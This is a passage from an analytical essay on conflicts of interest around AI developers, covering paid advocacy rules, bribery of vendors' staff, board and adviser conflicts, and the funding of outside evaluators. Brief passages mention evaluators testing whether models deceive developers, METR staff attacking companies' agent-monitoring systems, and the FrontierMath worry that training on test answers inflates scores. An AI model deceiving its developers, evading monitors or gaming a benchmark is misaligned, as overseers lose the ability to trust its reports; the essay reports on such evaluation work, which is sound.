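Owen Paterson, a Conservative MP and former cabinet minister, was a consultant to two companies. Randox, which makes medical tests, paid him £8,333 a month from April 2017 for 16 hours' work, twice what it had paid before. Lynn's Country Foods, a meat processor, paid him £12,000 a year. The two jobs together paid about £112,000 a year, more than his salary as an MP. He had declared both in the public register but had no written contract with either company.

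The House of Commons Committee on Standards' *Mr Owen Paterson* (2021) upheld the Commissioner's finding that he had broken the rule in 14 approaches between October 2016 and July 2018:

- three to the Food Standards Agency about Randox and tests for antibiotics in milk
- seven to the same agency about Lynn's, concerning a rival's mislabelled ham and a product Lynn's used to cure bacon
- four to ministers at the Department for International Development about Randox's blood-testing technology.

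Paterson's main defence was that he had been reporting serious wrongs, which the rules allowed. He also said he knew the subject and had judged the approaches right. The House of Commons Committee on Standards accepted this defence for only one meeting, his first with the agency about milk. At other times he had promoted his clients' products or followed up on their behalf, and the exception covered only evidence of the wrong itself, where any benefit to the client was incidental. The committee did not doubt his sincerity and accepted that his approaches might have done some good, but held that the ban applies to good causes as well as bad ones. He could instead have returned six months' fees, asked Randox to find an MP it wasn't paying, or written about the problems in a newspaper.

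The committee called this "an egregious case of paid advocacy" and recommended suspending him for 30 sitting days. Paterson told HuffPost UK that the process was "biased" and "not fair", and complained that nobody had heard his witnesses, although the committee had read their written statements. On 3 November 2021 the Commons voted by 250 to 232, with the government's support, to put off the suspension and review the disciplinary system. After a public outcry the government changed its mind the next day, and Paterson resigned from Parliament, maintaining his innocence. His party lost the by-election for his seat.

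The case shows some of the strengths of a ban. Paterson had registered both jobs and usually mentioned them in meetings, so disclosure had worked about as well as anyone could expect, but the approaches still went on for nearly two years. Under the ban, nobody had to prove that Randox paid him to write to a minister. But someone still had to enforce it. The Commissioner opened her inquiry after *The Guardian* published documents obtained under freedom of information law, which does not apply to an AI company's internal messages. After the finding, many of his colleagues tried to protect him. Executives might do the same for a star researcher, so an outside director or law firm should decide serious cases.

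In 2023 undercover reporters from *The Times* filmed another MP, Scott Benton, offering to lobby ministers for a company that did not exist. CIPR's *MP faces suspension for offer to breach lobbying rules* quotes the standards committee's view that this would have broken the lobbying rules if he had been paid. Because he had not been paid, the committee found instead that he had damaged the reputation of the House. An AI developer's rule against paid advocacy should therefore also forbid offers to do it.

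### American officials

Two sections of the US criminal code restrict federal officials from representing outsiders before the government. Section 203 bars officials, including members of Congress, from taking pay for representing someone before a federal agency or court in a matter in which the United States has a direct and substantial interest, such as a contract, claim or investigation. It applies even if someone else does the representing, so an official cannot take a share of her law partner's fees for such work. Section 205 bars federal employees, though not members of Congress, from acting as anyone's agent or attorney in these matters, with or without pay. Violating either section carries the same maximum sentences as breaking the federal recusal rule.

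Section 205 covers unpaid work, which avoids arguments about whether a dinner or a favour was a payment. It therefore needs exceptions, such as one that lets an official represent her parents or child with her superior's approval. Both sections restrict temporary outside experts less, generally covering only matters they worked on themselves and, after 60 days' service in a year, matters before their own agency.

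The two sections concern representation and generally let an official help behind the scenes. She could correct a friend's draft bid at home, as long as she did not present it or get paid for someone else's presenting it. A rule with the same limit would leave a serious gap at an AI developer, where the person who writes the comparison of two suppliers often has more influence than the person who presents it.

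### A rule for an AI developer

No general law in the United States or Britain bans paid advocacy inside private companies. Once an employer has agreed to a supplier's payment, bribery law and the duty of loyalty usually no longer stand in the way, and the employee can lawfully argue for the supplier in every meeting. A developer that wants to prevent this has to write the ban into its own policies, and into its contracts with advisers. A short version might read:

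> Anyone who has received money or another benefit from an outside party in the past 12 months, or who seeks or firmly expects one, must not argue inside the company for a decision that would materially benefit that party in particular, or help anyone else argue for it. They may answer factual questions from the people deciding, and may report evidence of danger or illegality at any time if they say who pays them. The restriction ends if they repay the past year's benefits and give up any still to come.

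If a cloud vendor pays an AI developer's engineer to train the vendor's staff, the rule clearly bars her from arguing for the vendor's contract, even if her manager approved the training or the vendor's bid is the cheapest. She also may not argue against the rival bid, since that would help the vendor just as much. If she stops the training in March and the contract is considered in October, the rule still applies to her unless she repays the previous year's fees.

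Bans on paid advocacy are weakest on factual questions. If the buyers ask her how often the vendor's servers failed last year, she can answer honestly and still choose which failures to describe. The buyers should put their questions in writing and ask the same questions of someone who has used the rival's servers.

Suppose a foreign ministry funds an adviser's research centre and she urges the developer to build a data centre in that country. Under a closely similar rule in the Commons, an MP whose trip a foreign government has funded may not, for 12 months, seek a financial or material benefit for that government. A data centre brings investment, jobs and scarce chips, so the developer's rule would stop the adviser. If she had agreed to argue at the ministry's direction, foreign-agent laws might also apply.

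A literal reading of the rule goes too far, though. It would bar a professor at a French public university from recommending a data centre site near Lyon, because the French state pays her salary. The developer could instead define the outside party as the ministry, state company or fund that wants the data centre, and any body whose spending it directs. That would allow a professor with a protected post to speak, but not an adviser on a grant that the ministry could cancel next year.

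If a safety researcher paid by a foundation argues for delaying a model's release, the rule doesn't apply as long as the foundation has no stake in any AI company, because it gains nothing material from the delay. The rule does apply if the money comes from a rival developer, which might win customers during the delay, though she could still report a dangerous test result. The Commons limit of a single approach suits a complaint to a minister better than a product that changes every week, so she should be free to report again whenever a new version produces new results.

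The hardest case is a researcher with a grant from a campaign group that exists to slow AI down. The group strongly wants a release delayed but makes no money from the delay, so a rule about funders' financial interests does not cover the grant, and some managers will feel that it should. Extending the rule to funders' causes would be one-sided, because the researcher would have to stay silent while others argued for release. Many of those people own shares in the developer, which may rise after a successful launch, and a rule about outside parties does not cover those shares. It is better to require the researcher to declare the grant, and to restrict her only if its terms or renewal depend on the position she takes at work.

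### Endorsements in public

Outside the company, American law relies on disclosure. Under the Federal Trade Commission's *Endorsement Guides*, last revised in 2023, people who recommend a product must clearly and conspicuously disclose any connection with the seller that the audience would not expect and that could affect how much weight it gives the recommendation. Such connections include payment, free products, early access and family ties. If a chip maker pays a well-known AI researcher to praise its processor online, she must disclose the payment where readers will notice it. She must also disclose where she works if she praises her employer's model.

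The guides explain how the agency interprets the general ban on deceptive advertising, so the agency still has to show that an undisclosed payment was deceptive. They also cover products, not policies. If a campaign group pays the same researcher to support a bill, she is not advertising anything, so the guides do not require her to disclose the fee. She may have to register as a lobbyist if she does enough of this work for pay, but an article or a podcast interview would not usually count.

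A developer can fill part of the gap by requiring staff to name any relevant payer whenever they use their job title in public. It could also reasonably ban paid endorsements of its suppliers, since readers will assume that an engineer who praises a chip knows what her employer thinks of it. It should be more careful about restricting opinions on legislation, because some states legally protect employees' political activity.

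### Political money at OpenAI

In 2026 a dispute over political donations divided OpenAI's staff. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates). The group opposes state-level AI regulation and wants a national framework instead, according to Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* (2026). It says it supports responsible federal rules. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that by October the group was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races.

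Some of Brockman's colleagues have funded the opposing side. In *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, Fearn (2026) counts seven current employees who gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed partly to counter Leading the Future. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that. Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, compared with $75.8 million for Leading the Future.

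OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, that the company had given nothing to any super PAC, and that it did not direct Leading the Future. Transformer challenged this separation in *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, reporting that the head of Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the group, had told the publication that "OpenAI is just one of" his four funders. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, had been consulted when the group was starting but was no longer involved.

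None of these donations is paid advocacy, because Brockman and the researchers gave the money rather than received it. Leading the Future is not known to pay Brockman, and nobody has suggested that Guardrails Alliance pays the researchers. Their gifts are evidence of what they already believe. The draft rule would leave both sides free to argue inside OpenAI for the policies they support, and it should. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI employees' giving lined up with that of Anthropic, their direct competitor, but agreeing with a rival is not the same as working for it. The conclusion would change if either group promised a donor a paid job, or if Anthropic secretly repaid an OpenAI researcher for a donation, which would be an outside payment and would also break the federal ban on donating in another person's name.

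Brockman's donations raise a question about whose views they represent, since he helps run a company that the legislation would regulate. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, which campaigns for disclosure of corporate political spending, told Fearn that boards should consider the risk to a company's reputation when an executive's giving overlaps with its business. Public filings show who gave what to a super PAC, but not who funds Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

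In the autumn, the Brockmans dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that Brockman called the group a "distraction" at OpenAI. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits pressure from staff. If that is right, open argument among colleagues stopped a donation that no rule against paid advocacy could have prohibited.

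## Contractors and vendors' staff

An AI developer can ban gifts, second jobs and paid advocacy among its employees because they have signed contracts with it, but many of its contractors have signed with another company instead. A data labeller may work for a vendor in another country, earn a small fraction of an engineer's pay and never have seen the developer's code of conduct.

Contractors also tend to set up their businesses to serve several clients. It is normal for a labelling firm to work for four rival developers, whereas an engineer with a second job at a rival has an obvious conflict of interest. A ban on outside income costs a well-paid engineer little, but it would put many freelancers out of business. The developer therefore has to distinguish a contractor's ordinary other clients from those that want something from the developer.

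### When bribery law reaches a contractor

Commercial bribery in New York depends on whether the employer consented to the payment, and a vendor's labeller is the vendor's employee. If a retailer secretly pays him to favour its products in his ratings, the vendor has not consented, and the payment is meant to influence work that is part of the vendor's business. A prosecutor could bring charges without deciding whether the labeller was also the developer's agent.

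Prosecution is harder if the vendor's managers know about the payment and take a share. The employer has consented, so the prosecutor would have to show that the labeller or the vendor was acting as the developer's agent. A vendor that negotiates data licences in the developer's name probably is an agent, while one that sells finished ratings looks more like a supplier, even if the developer gives it detailed instructions. Calling the vendor an "independent contractor" in the contract does not decide whether it is an agent, because courts look at how the two companies actually work together.

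Liability under the UK's Bribery Act depends more on what people would reasonably expect of someone doing the work than on legal agency, so a labeller who takes money to skew ratings could be guilty even if his own managers approved.

A company's liability under section 7 for failing to prevent bribery depends on whether the payer was an "associated person", the Act's term for someone who performs services for the company. The law presumes that employees do. For contractors, a court considers all the circumstances. Suppose a developer hires an agency to license newspaper archives, and the agency's negotiator bribes a publisher's manager to get a lower price. The developer could be liable. It probably would not be if the negotiator worked for a subcontractor it had never dealt with, because government guidance on the Act suggests that subcontractors usually perform services for the firm that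 hired them.

Section 7 does not cover taking bribes, so it gives a developer good reason to supervise contractors who negotiate on the developer's behalf, but hardly any reason to supervise those who label its data or handle customer complaints.

### What only a contract can add

A developer's own rules reach a vendor's staff only if its contract obliges the vendor to impose them.

| Term | What the contract should require | What happens without it |
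|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The vendor asks each worker about other jobs, clients and relevant family ties, and tells the developer about any conflict | The developer has no right to the information, and the vendor may never collect it |
| Gifts | Workers accept nothing from the developer's rivals or from anyone who wants to influence the work | Only the vendor's gift rule applies, if it has one |
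| Audit | An auditor can inspect records of who opened what, and of how the vendor handled conflicts | The developer has to trust the vendor's account |
| Termination | The developer can have a worker taken off the project at once, and can leave if the vendor hides a payment | The developer may have to prove a breach or keep paying until the contract ends |
| Subcontracting | Every firm further down the chain accepts the same terms | The rules stop at the first vendor |

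Vendors will probably resist the audit term most, because their records also contain other clients' secrets. An independent auditor who reports only the breaches that concern the developer would address much of that objection. In the United States, a developer that controls a vendor's workers too closely can become their joint employer, with legal duties towards them, so it is safer for the developer to make the vendor responsible for discipline.

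The subcontracting term matters because the firm at the end of a chain may have no direct relationship with the company whose data it holds. In *Baton v. Ledger SAS* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), customers of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, sued over a leak they blamed partly on employees of TaskUs, an outsourcing firm. TaskUs worked for Shopify, which ran Ledger's online shop.

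### The Coinbase case

TaskUs was also a vendor in the best-documented recent case of outsiders paying contract workers. From December 2024, criminals recruited overseas support agents for Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, and paid them for customers' records. Weiss and Roberts (2025), in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*, report that the criminals obtained data on more than 69,000 customers. According to Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach*, the records could include names, addresses, images of identity documents and transaction histories, but not passwords or private keys. The criminals wanted the details to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to hand over money.

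On 11 May 2025 someone emailed Coinbase to demand $20 million for keeping the data private. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the attackers' arrest and conviction. It estimated the total cost of the incident at $180 million to $400 million. Coinbase paid $311.2 million in cash in 2025 for customer reimbursements and direct legal costs, according to its annual report, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026).

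Coinbase said that it had dismissed the people involved, but some of them were employees of TaskUs. TaskUs told Weiss and Roberts that it had identified two people who illegally accessed a client's information, and that they had been recruited by a wider campaign that also affected the client's other vendors. In January 2025, TaskUs laid off 226 people who worked on the Coinbase account in Indore, India. If only two of them took money, more than 200 people lost their jobs because of what their colleagues did. But HODL FM reports that the customers suing TaskUs allege, in their amended complaint, that the scheme went well beyond frontline staff and that about 300 people were dismissed.

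In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced that police in Hyderabad had arrested a former support agent and said there were "more still to come" (The Week, 2025).

A US judicial panel sent the customers' lawsuits to one federal judge in New York, Edgardo Ramos. According to Blockworks' *Coinbase data breach victims mull legal strategy*, some of the customers' lawyers prefer to pursue TaskUs because Coinbase's user agreement could force claims against the exchange into private arbitration. TaskUs says the claims have no merit. In July 2026, more than a year after the theft became public, the judge dismissed part of the case against TaskUs (Perera, 2026, *TaskUs Trims Claims From Coinbase Breach Suit*), but the courts had not yet settled how far the vendor was responsible.

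The case shows that criminals will seek out a vendor's junior staff who have access to something valuable, and that the damage can far exceed what those staff earn. An AI developer's support contractors are in a similar position if they can read users' accounts and conversations.

The Coinbase case is much weaker evidence about data labellers. Stolen customer records are useful to many fraudsters, whereas rating instructions would interest perhaps a dozen rival companies, which would risk prosecution by buying them. A labeller also usually sees a stream of separate tasks, not a searchable database. The Coinbase agents copied information, while the particular danger with labellers is that they could distort it. The case does not show how often anyone has tried to pay labellers to do so.

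### When the whole vendor has a conflict

A single worker can have a personal conflict of interest, such as a labeller whose wife works for a rival developer. The vendor can deal with this by moving him to another project. A vendor can also have a conflict as a company, because of who owns it or who else it serves, even if all its staff are honest and have no outside interests.

In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a large supplier of labelled training data whose customers included Google and OpenAI. *How Meta's $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up* (Nguyen, 2025) describes the stake as 49% of the company, without voting rights. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead a new "superintelligence" unit at Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board. He therefore owed loyalty to Scale, which held confidential instructions from Meta's rivals, while he ran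 a project at Meta that competed with those rivals.

Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to pay it about $200 million that year. Within days of the news of Meta's deal, Google was preparing to leave, according to five unnamed sources in Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). Storyboard18, relaying Reuters, says that customers feared exposing their research priorities and plans to a competitor. *Meta's $14.3 Billion Stake in Scale AI Sparks Client Exodus* (Chawla, 2025) reports that Microsoft and xAI were also reconsidering their work with Scale. OpenAI's finance chief at first indicated that OpenAI would keep working with Scale, but days later Fortune (2025) reported that it was phasing Scale out. OpenAI had reportedly begun to reduce its use of Scale before the deal, so its departure is less clearly a reaction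 to Meta.

Data Phoenix reports that Scale insisted it remained independent and would protect its customers' data. None of these accounts offers evidence that Meta saw a competitor's material. But the customers had no easy way to check, and a shareholder without votes can still gain from a company's information, particularly when the shareholder's own executive sits on the board. Asking individual labellers about their outside interests would not have revealed this conflict, because it came from the company's owner.

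### The American procurement rules

The US government's procurement rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), treat the two kinds of conflict separately. They do not apply to a private developer's dealings with its own vendors, but a developer could copy much of them.

The clause on individuals, *52.203-16 Preventing Personal Conflicts of Interest* (2020), covers contractors' employees who help an agency to buy things, for example by writing a specification or advising on which supplier to choose. The contractor has to:

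- collect a disclosure of interests from each of these employees on assigning them to the task
- keep them off any task for which they have a conflict that it cannot prevent or adequately reduce
- forbid them to use non-public information for personal gain, and have them sign a confidentiality agreement
- discipline those who break the rules
- report each violation to the agency as soon as it finds one, and say what it will do about it.

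The National Law Review lists the interests that count, including a person's or close family member's shares and other income, negotiations for a new job, and gifts. An interest too small to impair someone's impartiality is exempt, though the rule sets no numerical threshold. Contractors must pass the clause on to certain subcontractors, according to Cleat's *Preventing Personal Conflicts of Interest*, and an agency can grant a waiver in exceptional cases.

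The clause has two exceptions that a developer should not copy. As SamSearch explains, it does not apply to a self-employed person who does all the work alone, so copying it would leave out freelance labellers. The 2011 final rule, reproduced by Justia (2011), also excludes purchases of commercial items, and labelling might well count as a commercial service.

*Subpart 9.5* of the FAR covers the conflicts of interest of whole organisations. Officials must look for these before awarding a contract, then avoid or reduce the serious ones. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* names the three types that have emerged from case law. A contractor has unequal access to information if its government work gives it an unfair advantage in competing for another contract. Its objectivity is impaired if it has to judge something in which it has a stake, such as its own product. The ground rules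 are biased if it helps write the terms of a competition it then enters.

The government is rewriting the whole regulation. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) calls this the most comprehensive rewrite in over 40 years, and agencies have been applying the new text while the formal process continues. According to Schwabe, the September 2025 version kept the duties on personal conflicts but left out a January 2025 proposal to move the rules on organisational conflicts into a new subpart with fuller definitions, which the government plans to handle separately. Perry and McCabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) continues to progress* (2026) reports that the formal proposals came out on 23 June 2026. The numbering may therefore change, but a developer can borrow the ideas now.

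### A labelling firm with two rival clients

Suppose a labelling firm has 300 workers and two clients, Alder and Birch, which are building competing models. Alder adapts the federal clause to cover everyone whose ratings go into its training data or who can see its unreleased outputs.

Before the project starts, the workers declare their interests to the labelling firm. One has a weekend job with a retailer whose products often come up in the answers, so the firm gives him medical questions instead. A team leader is negotiating for a job at Birch, so the firm moves her, on the same pay, before she sees anything from Alder's next model. A third worker, who does weekend labelling for a university, can carry on because the university wants nothing from Alder.

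The $5,000 threshold from American health research would be far too high for vendors' staff. A support agent at TaskUs in India earned $500 to $700 a month, according to a source of Weiss and Roberts, so $5,000 is more than seven months' pay. It would be better for Alder to have vendors' staff report payments of any size connected with the project.

The firm's own conflicts need different remedies.

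| Type of conflict | How it could arise | What Alder could require |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access to information | From Alder's instructions, the firm's managers learn that it is building a legal assistant, and they advise Birch to do the same | Separate teams, managers and storage for the two clients, and a ban on reusing what the firm learns |
| Impaired objectivity | The firm compares Alder's answers with Birch's, and Birch is a far bigger customer | Hiding which model wrote each answer, and paying another firm to repeat a sample |
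| Biased ground rules | The firm helps Alder to write the quality standard for next year's labelling contract, then bids for it | A choice between writing the standard and bidding |

If Birch then buys 49% of the firm, separate teams are no longer enough, because the managers who supervise both teams now work for a company that Birch partly owns. The check that federal rules require before a contract is signed would not have found this conflict, which came later. Alder needs a clause that requires the firm to give notice of any such sale, lets Alder leave without penalty and makes the firm delete Alder's material. Even then, the managers would still remember what they had learned, and finding a new supplier in the middle of training a model could delay Alder by weeks.

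The federal model also depends heavily on contractors reporting their own failures. The government can bar a contractor from future work for knowingly concealing certain crimes, but Alder can only take its business elsewhere. Losing that business will worry the labelling firm if Alder provides half its revenue, but hardly at all if Alder provides 2%. A small developer should therefore insist on an independent audit and on a way for the firm's workers to tell the developer directly if someone approaches them.

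### Exclusivity, higher pay or narrower access

A developer could demand that its contractors work for nobody else. This would remove the conflict between Alder and Birch but be expensive, because the labelling firm would have to cover all its costs from one client. Freelancers would need guaranteed hours in return, and forbidding them other work would make a court more likely to treat them as employees. Exclusivity also wouldn't prevent bribes, since a worker who sells customer records is already breaking a rule, and the developer's rival could still buy the vendor.

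Higher pay is meant to make bribes less tempting. Sergio Garcia, who runs a firm that investigates cryptocurrency crime, told Weiss and Roberts that support agents are the weakest point because they have "an economic reason" to accept a bribe. Doubling a wage of $600 a month for the 226 people in Indore would have cost about $1.6 million a year, roughly 0.5% of what Coinbase paid out in 2025. The raise would have been worth its cost if it had cut the yearly chance of such a breach by half a percentage point, though Coinbase would have needed to raise pay at its other sites too.

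But a rise of that size might not have had any effect. The customers suing TaskUs allege that agents received up to $200 a record. At that price, a worker on the doubled wage could still earn a month's pay by selling six records. Workers with better jobs have more to lose, but that deters them only if they expect to be caught. Michael Kail took kickbacks at Netflix on a vice-president's salary, so low pay is not the only reason people accept kickbacks.

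Narrower access limits the damage even if some workers are willing to sell data. If a support agent can open only the accounts of customers who have asked for help, and only while the request is open, a bribe buys dozens of records rather than thousands. TechRadar's *Coinbase reveals insider breach did take place, customer info compromised* describes a separate incident in which one contractor improperly viewed the data of about 30 Coinbase customers. Coinbase has not said why the number was so small.

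For labelling, the equivalent is to limit how much any one person's rating counts. Suppose three people compare each pair of answers and the majority decides. If the two honest raters disagree about 20% of the pairs, a bribed third can decide those but cannot change the result on the rest. The developer pays for three ratings instead of one, and the bribed rater will stand out if she keeps siding with the same retailer. Limiting access has drawbacks too, because it slows support and labellers make more mistakes when they know little about a project.

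A developer should probably start by limiting access, since it can do this through the design of its own systems without knowing which of a vendor's workers might be tempted. Where contractors handle customers' records, higher pay is an inexpensive additional safeguard. Exclusivity is worth paying for only with small teams that see unreleased models, and only for a limited time. The developer should also pay those teams for any weeks when it has no work for them.

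## Advisers, directors and outside evaluators

AI developers often choose advisers for their connections elsewhere. An investor on the board knows which start-ups are doing well, a professor brings a university's reputation, and people trust an evaluator's report because the evaluator works for somebody else. Many of these people spend only a few days a month on the developer's business. A ban on outside work suits full-time engineers, but it would leave a developer with hardly any advisers.

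The developer's own fee can create a conflict of interest for an adviser whom outsiders expect to be independent, whereas the concern with an engineer is payment from someone other than her employer. Bribery law does not help with the adviser's fee, because the developer has consented to a payment it makes itself.

### Directors with other AI interests

Directors may run other businesses, and many do, but they still owe the company a fiduciary duty. Under Delaware law, they may not take a business opportunity that belongs to the company, such as the chance to buy a start-up in its line of work, unless the company has given up its claim. SpaceX has done so in its charter. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court held that someone who sits on two boards owes undiluted loyalty to both.

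A director of two competing companies may be unable to serve both loyally. Suppose she learns that one developer will cut its prices in June, then attends a board meeting of another that is setting its own. If she speaks, she betrays the first company, and if she keeps quiet, she gives the second less than her best advice. Even if she leaves the room, the second board could guess that something is coming. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American antitrust law, therefore forbids one person to be a director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size, whether or not any harm results. It doesn't forbid a director to own shares in a rival or to advise one.

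Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left OpenAI's board in March 2023. He was a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups building on AI models, and he said he wanted to avoid future conflicts of interest. He had also co-founded Inflection AI, which was developing a rival chatbot, and he sat on the board of Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Semafor later reported that he was privately unhappy about leaving. Recusal would have worked poorly, because the board could hardly discuss strategy without touching on Microsoft, rival models or start-ups. But his departure deprived the board of one of its most experienced members. Two other directors also left that year, and the remaining six split over Sam Altman's dismissal in November.

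Bret Taylor is chairman of OpenAI while also running Sierra, a company he co-founded that sells AI agents for customer service. Sierra pays to use models from OpenAI and other developers, and it would compete with OpenAI if OpenAI sold a similar product. Taylor can leave the room when the board discusses a contract with Sierra. It is harder to say what he should do when the board discusses OpenAI's model prices, which affect Sierra along with thousands of other companies. If the board followed the House of Commons rule on paid advocacy, he could speak about prices, because the benefit would be so widely shared, but probably not about whether OpenAI should sell customer service agents.

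Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety and security committee, which can delay a release. He also co-founded Gray Swan, which tests how well AI models resist misuse and has tested OpenAI's. Nothing suggests that he has favoured Gray Swan, and the expertise he uses there is a good reason to have him on the committee. But someone else should decide whether Gray Swan's tests were thorough enough, or whether OpenAI should buy more.

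Anthropic has a stricter rule for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who can appoint directors. The trustees hold no shares in the company. Jason Matheny, who headed the research organisation RAND, resigned as a trustee in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

### Professors and research money

Professors who advise developers need money and computing power for their laboratories and jobs for their students, though they rarely run competing companies. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. They used research on tobacco, much of which relied on documents released through litigation, to identify four purposes of such funding: looking responsible, influencing universities' decisions, influencing what individual scientists study, and finding sympathetic academics.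 They then looked for similar behaviour at 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

They found that at least two of these companies had paid for top-level sponsorship of NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, every year since 2015. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of the conference's workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for one of the companies. The exception was a workshop on financial services featuring the heads of AI at four big banks. Google had sponsored all three meetings of FAccT, a conference on the social effects of technology, and Microsoft and Facebook had each sponsored two. According to *WIRED*'s account of the study, more than half of the AI professors at four leading universities who disclosed their funding had received money from large technology companies.

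These counts show how common the ties were, but not whether the money changed anybody's conclusions. Many AI researchers move between universities and companies, so a workshop could have an organiser from Google without Google having planned it. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that they cannot prove an intention to influence academics, but argue that the incentives distort research anyway. They also point out that Google used the same reasoning when it dismissed critical reports by the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, because the group had received funding from Oracle, which had an interest in hurting Google.

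*The Elephant in the Room* (Mohamed Abdalla, Jan Philip Wahle and colleagues, 2023) examined 78,187 publications on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, and found that industry presence among authors grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022. A developer looking for an academic adviser with no ties to any AI company therefore has fewer candidates, most of whom have colleagues or former students in the industry.

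The terms of the money probably matter more than whether there is any. If a developer gives a professor $300,000 a year and decides each spring whether to continue, she has a reason to please it whenever it asks her opinion. If it pays her university three years' funding up front and cannot take the money back, she has less to fear, though she may still hope for another grant. A developer that wants her to judge its safety work should at least avoid deciding on her grant at the same time.

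### Evaluators' rules on pay and shares

Two of the best-known evaluators have opposite policies on payment. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users or developers, generally asks clients to pay the market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends this as part of building an industry in which evaluators earn a fair income. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their systems, takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*. The table compares their rules with the standards that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose for companies' safety auditors in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

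| | Apollo Research | METR | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | Yes, but never dependent on the result | None | Acceptable for now if they do not depend on the result |
| Other support | No separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate | No money from AI companies or donations from frontier developers' employees, but free use of models | No heavy reliance on one client, and disclosure of financial ties |
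| Staff with a financial interest | Recused from that evaluation | Conflicts reduced where possible, and the rest disclosed in the report | Lead auditors may hold no direct equity in the company; others must disclose theirs |

Owning shares in the developer creates a bigger conflict of interest for an evaluator than for an engineer choosing software. A poor choice of software would barely change the value of the engineer's shares, but a report that a model is unsafe could delay a launch and affect the whole company. If an evaluator holds $1 million of the developer's shares and her report lowers the price by 5%, she loses $50,000.

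Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from owning shares, because many experts on frontier AI own some and excluding them all could leave too few people to do the work. Former employees of a private company may also be unable to sell their shares quickly. Under the proposal, someone who has just left a developer could still work on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor. This is a reasonable compromise for a minor question, but if the subcontractor is the only person on the team who understands, say, biological weapons, her answer could decide the outcome. Apollo's rule is safer because it removes her from the evaluation. An auditor who cannot spare her could have someone without shares repeat her most important tests.

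METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and sold all her equity in the company to reduce any real or apparent conflict with METR's work. When she left OpenAI, she also signed an agreement that included a promise not to disparage it, which she later understood was unlikely to be enforceable. An evaluator's conflict-of-interest form should cover such promises as well as financial interests.

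An evaluator that refuses fees can still have ties to developers. METR relies on free access to developers' models for its evaluations, research and engineering, and a developer could withdraw that access. METR has also received some donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Nothing indicates that Tallinn has tried to influence METR's findings, and he has long funded work on AI risk. But a ban on donations from developers' employees does not cover developers' shareholders, who may have far more at stake.

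METR probably values access to developers' systems more than any fee. It said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on safety or capabilities. It stood by its conclusions, but wanted clearer standards in future for what companies must disclose. A reader commented that, according to a footnote, companies could leave the exercise silently at any time and METR had held back some unflattering claims to protect its relationships with them. Evaluators could therefore face much the same pressure whether or not they charge a fee.

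That pressure has not prevented critical findings. METR's *Updates* describes two three-week exercises in 2026 in which its staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. The staff found new weaknesses in both exercises, and METR published accounts of them. Readers cannot tell whether those accounts would have been different if METR had not needed the companies' cooperation.

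### The FrontierMath dispute

The best-known dispute about an evaluator's funding concerns FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. At about the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

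In January 2025 a user of the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Some might have refused to help a developer improve its models. It also emerged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. A developer that trained a model on them could get a high score without improving the model's general mathematical ability.

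Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that the organisation should have been more open. He said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the problems. Epoch kept a separate set of problems whose solutions OpenAI could not see, to check the results independently. Epoch's lead mathematician thought OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

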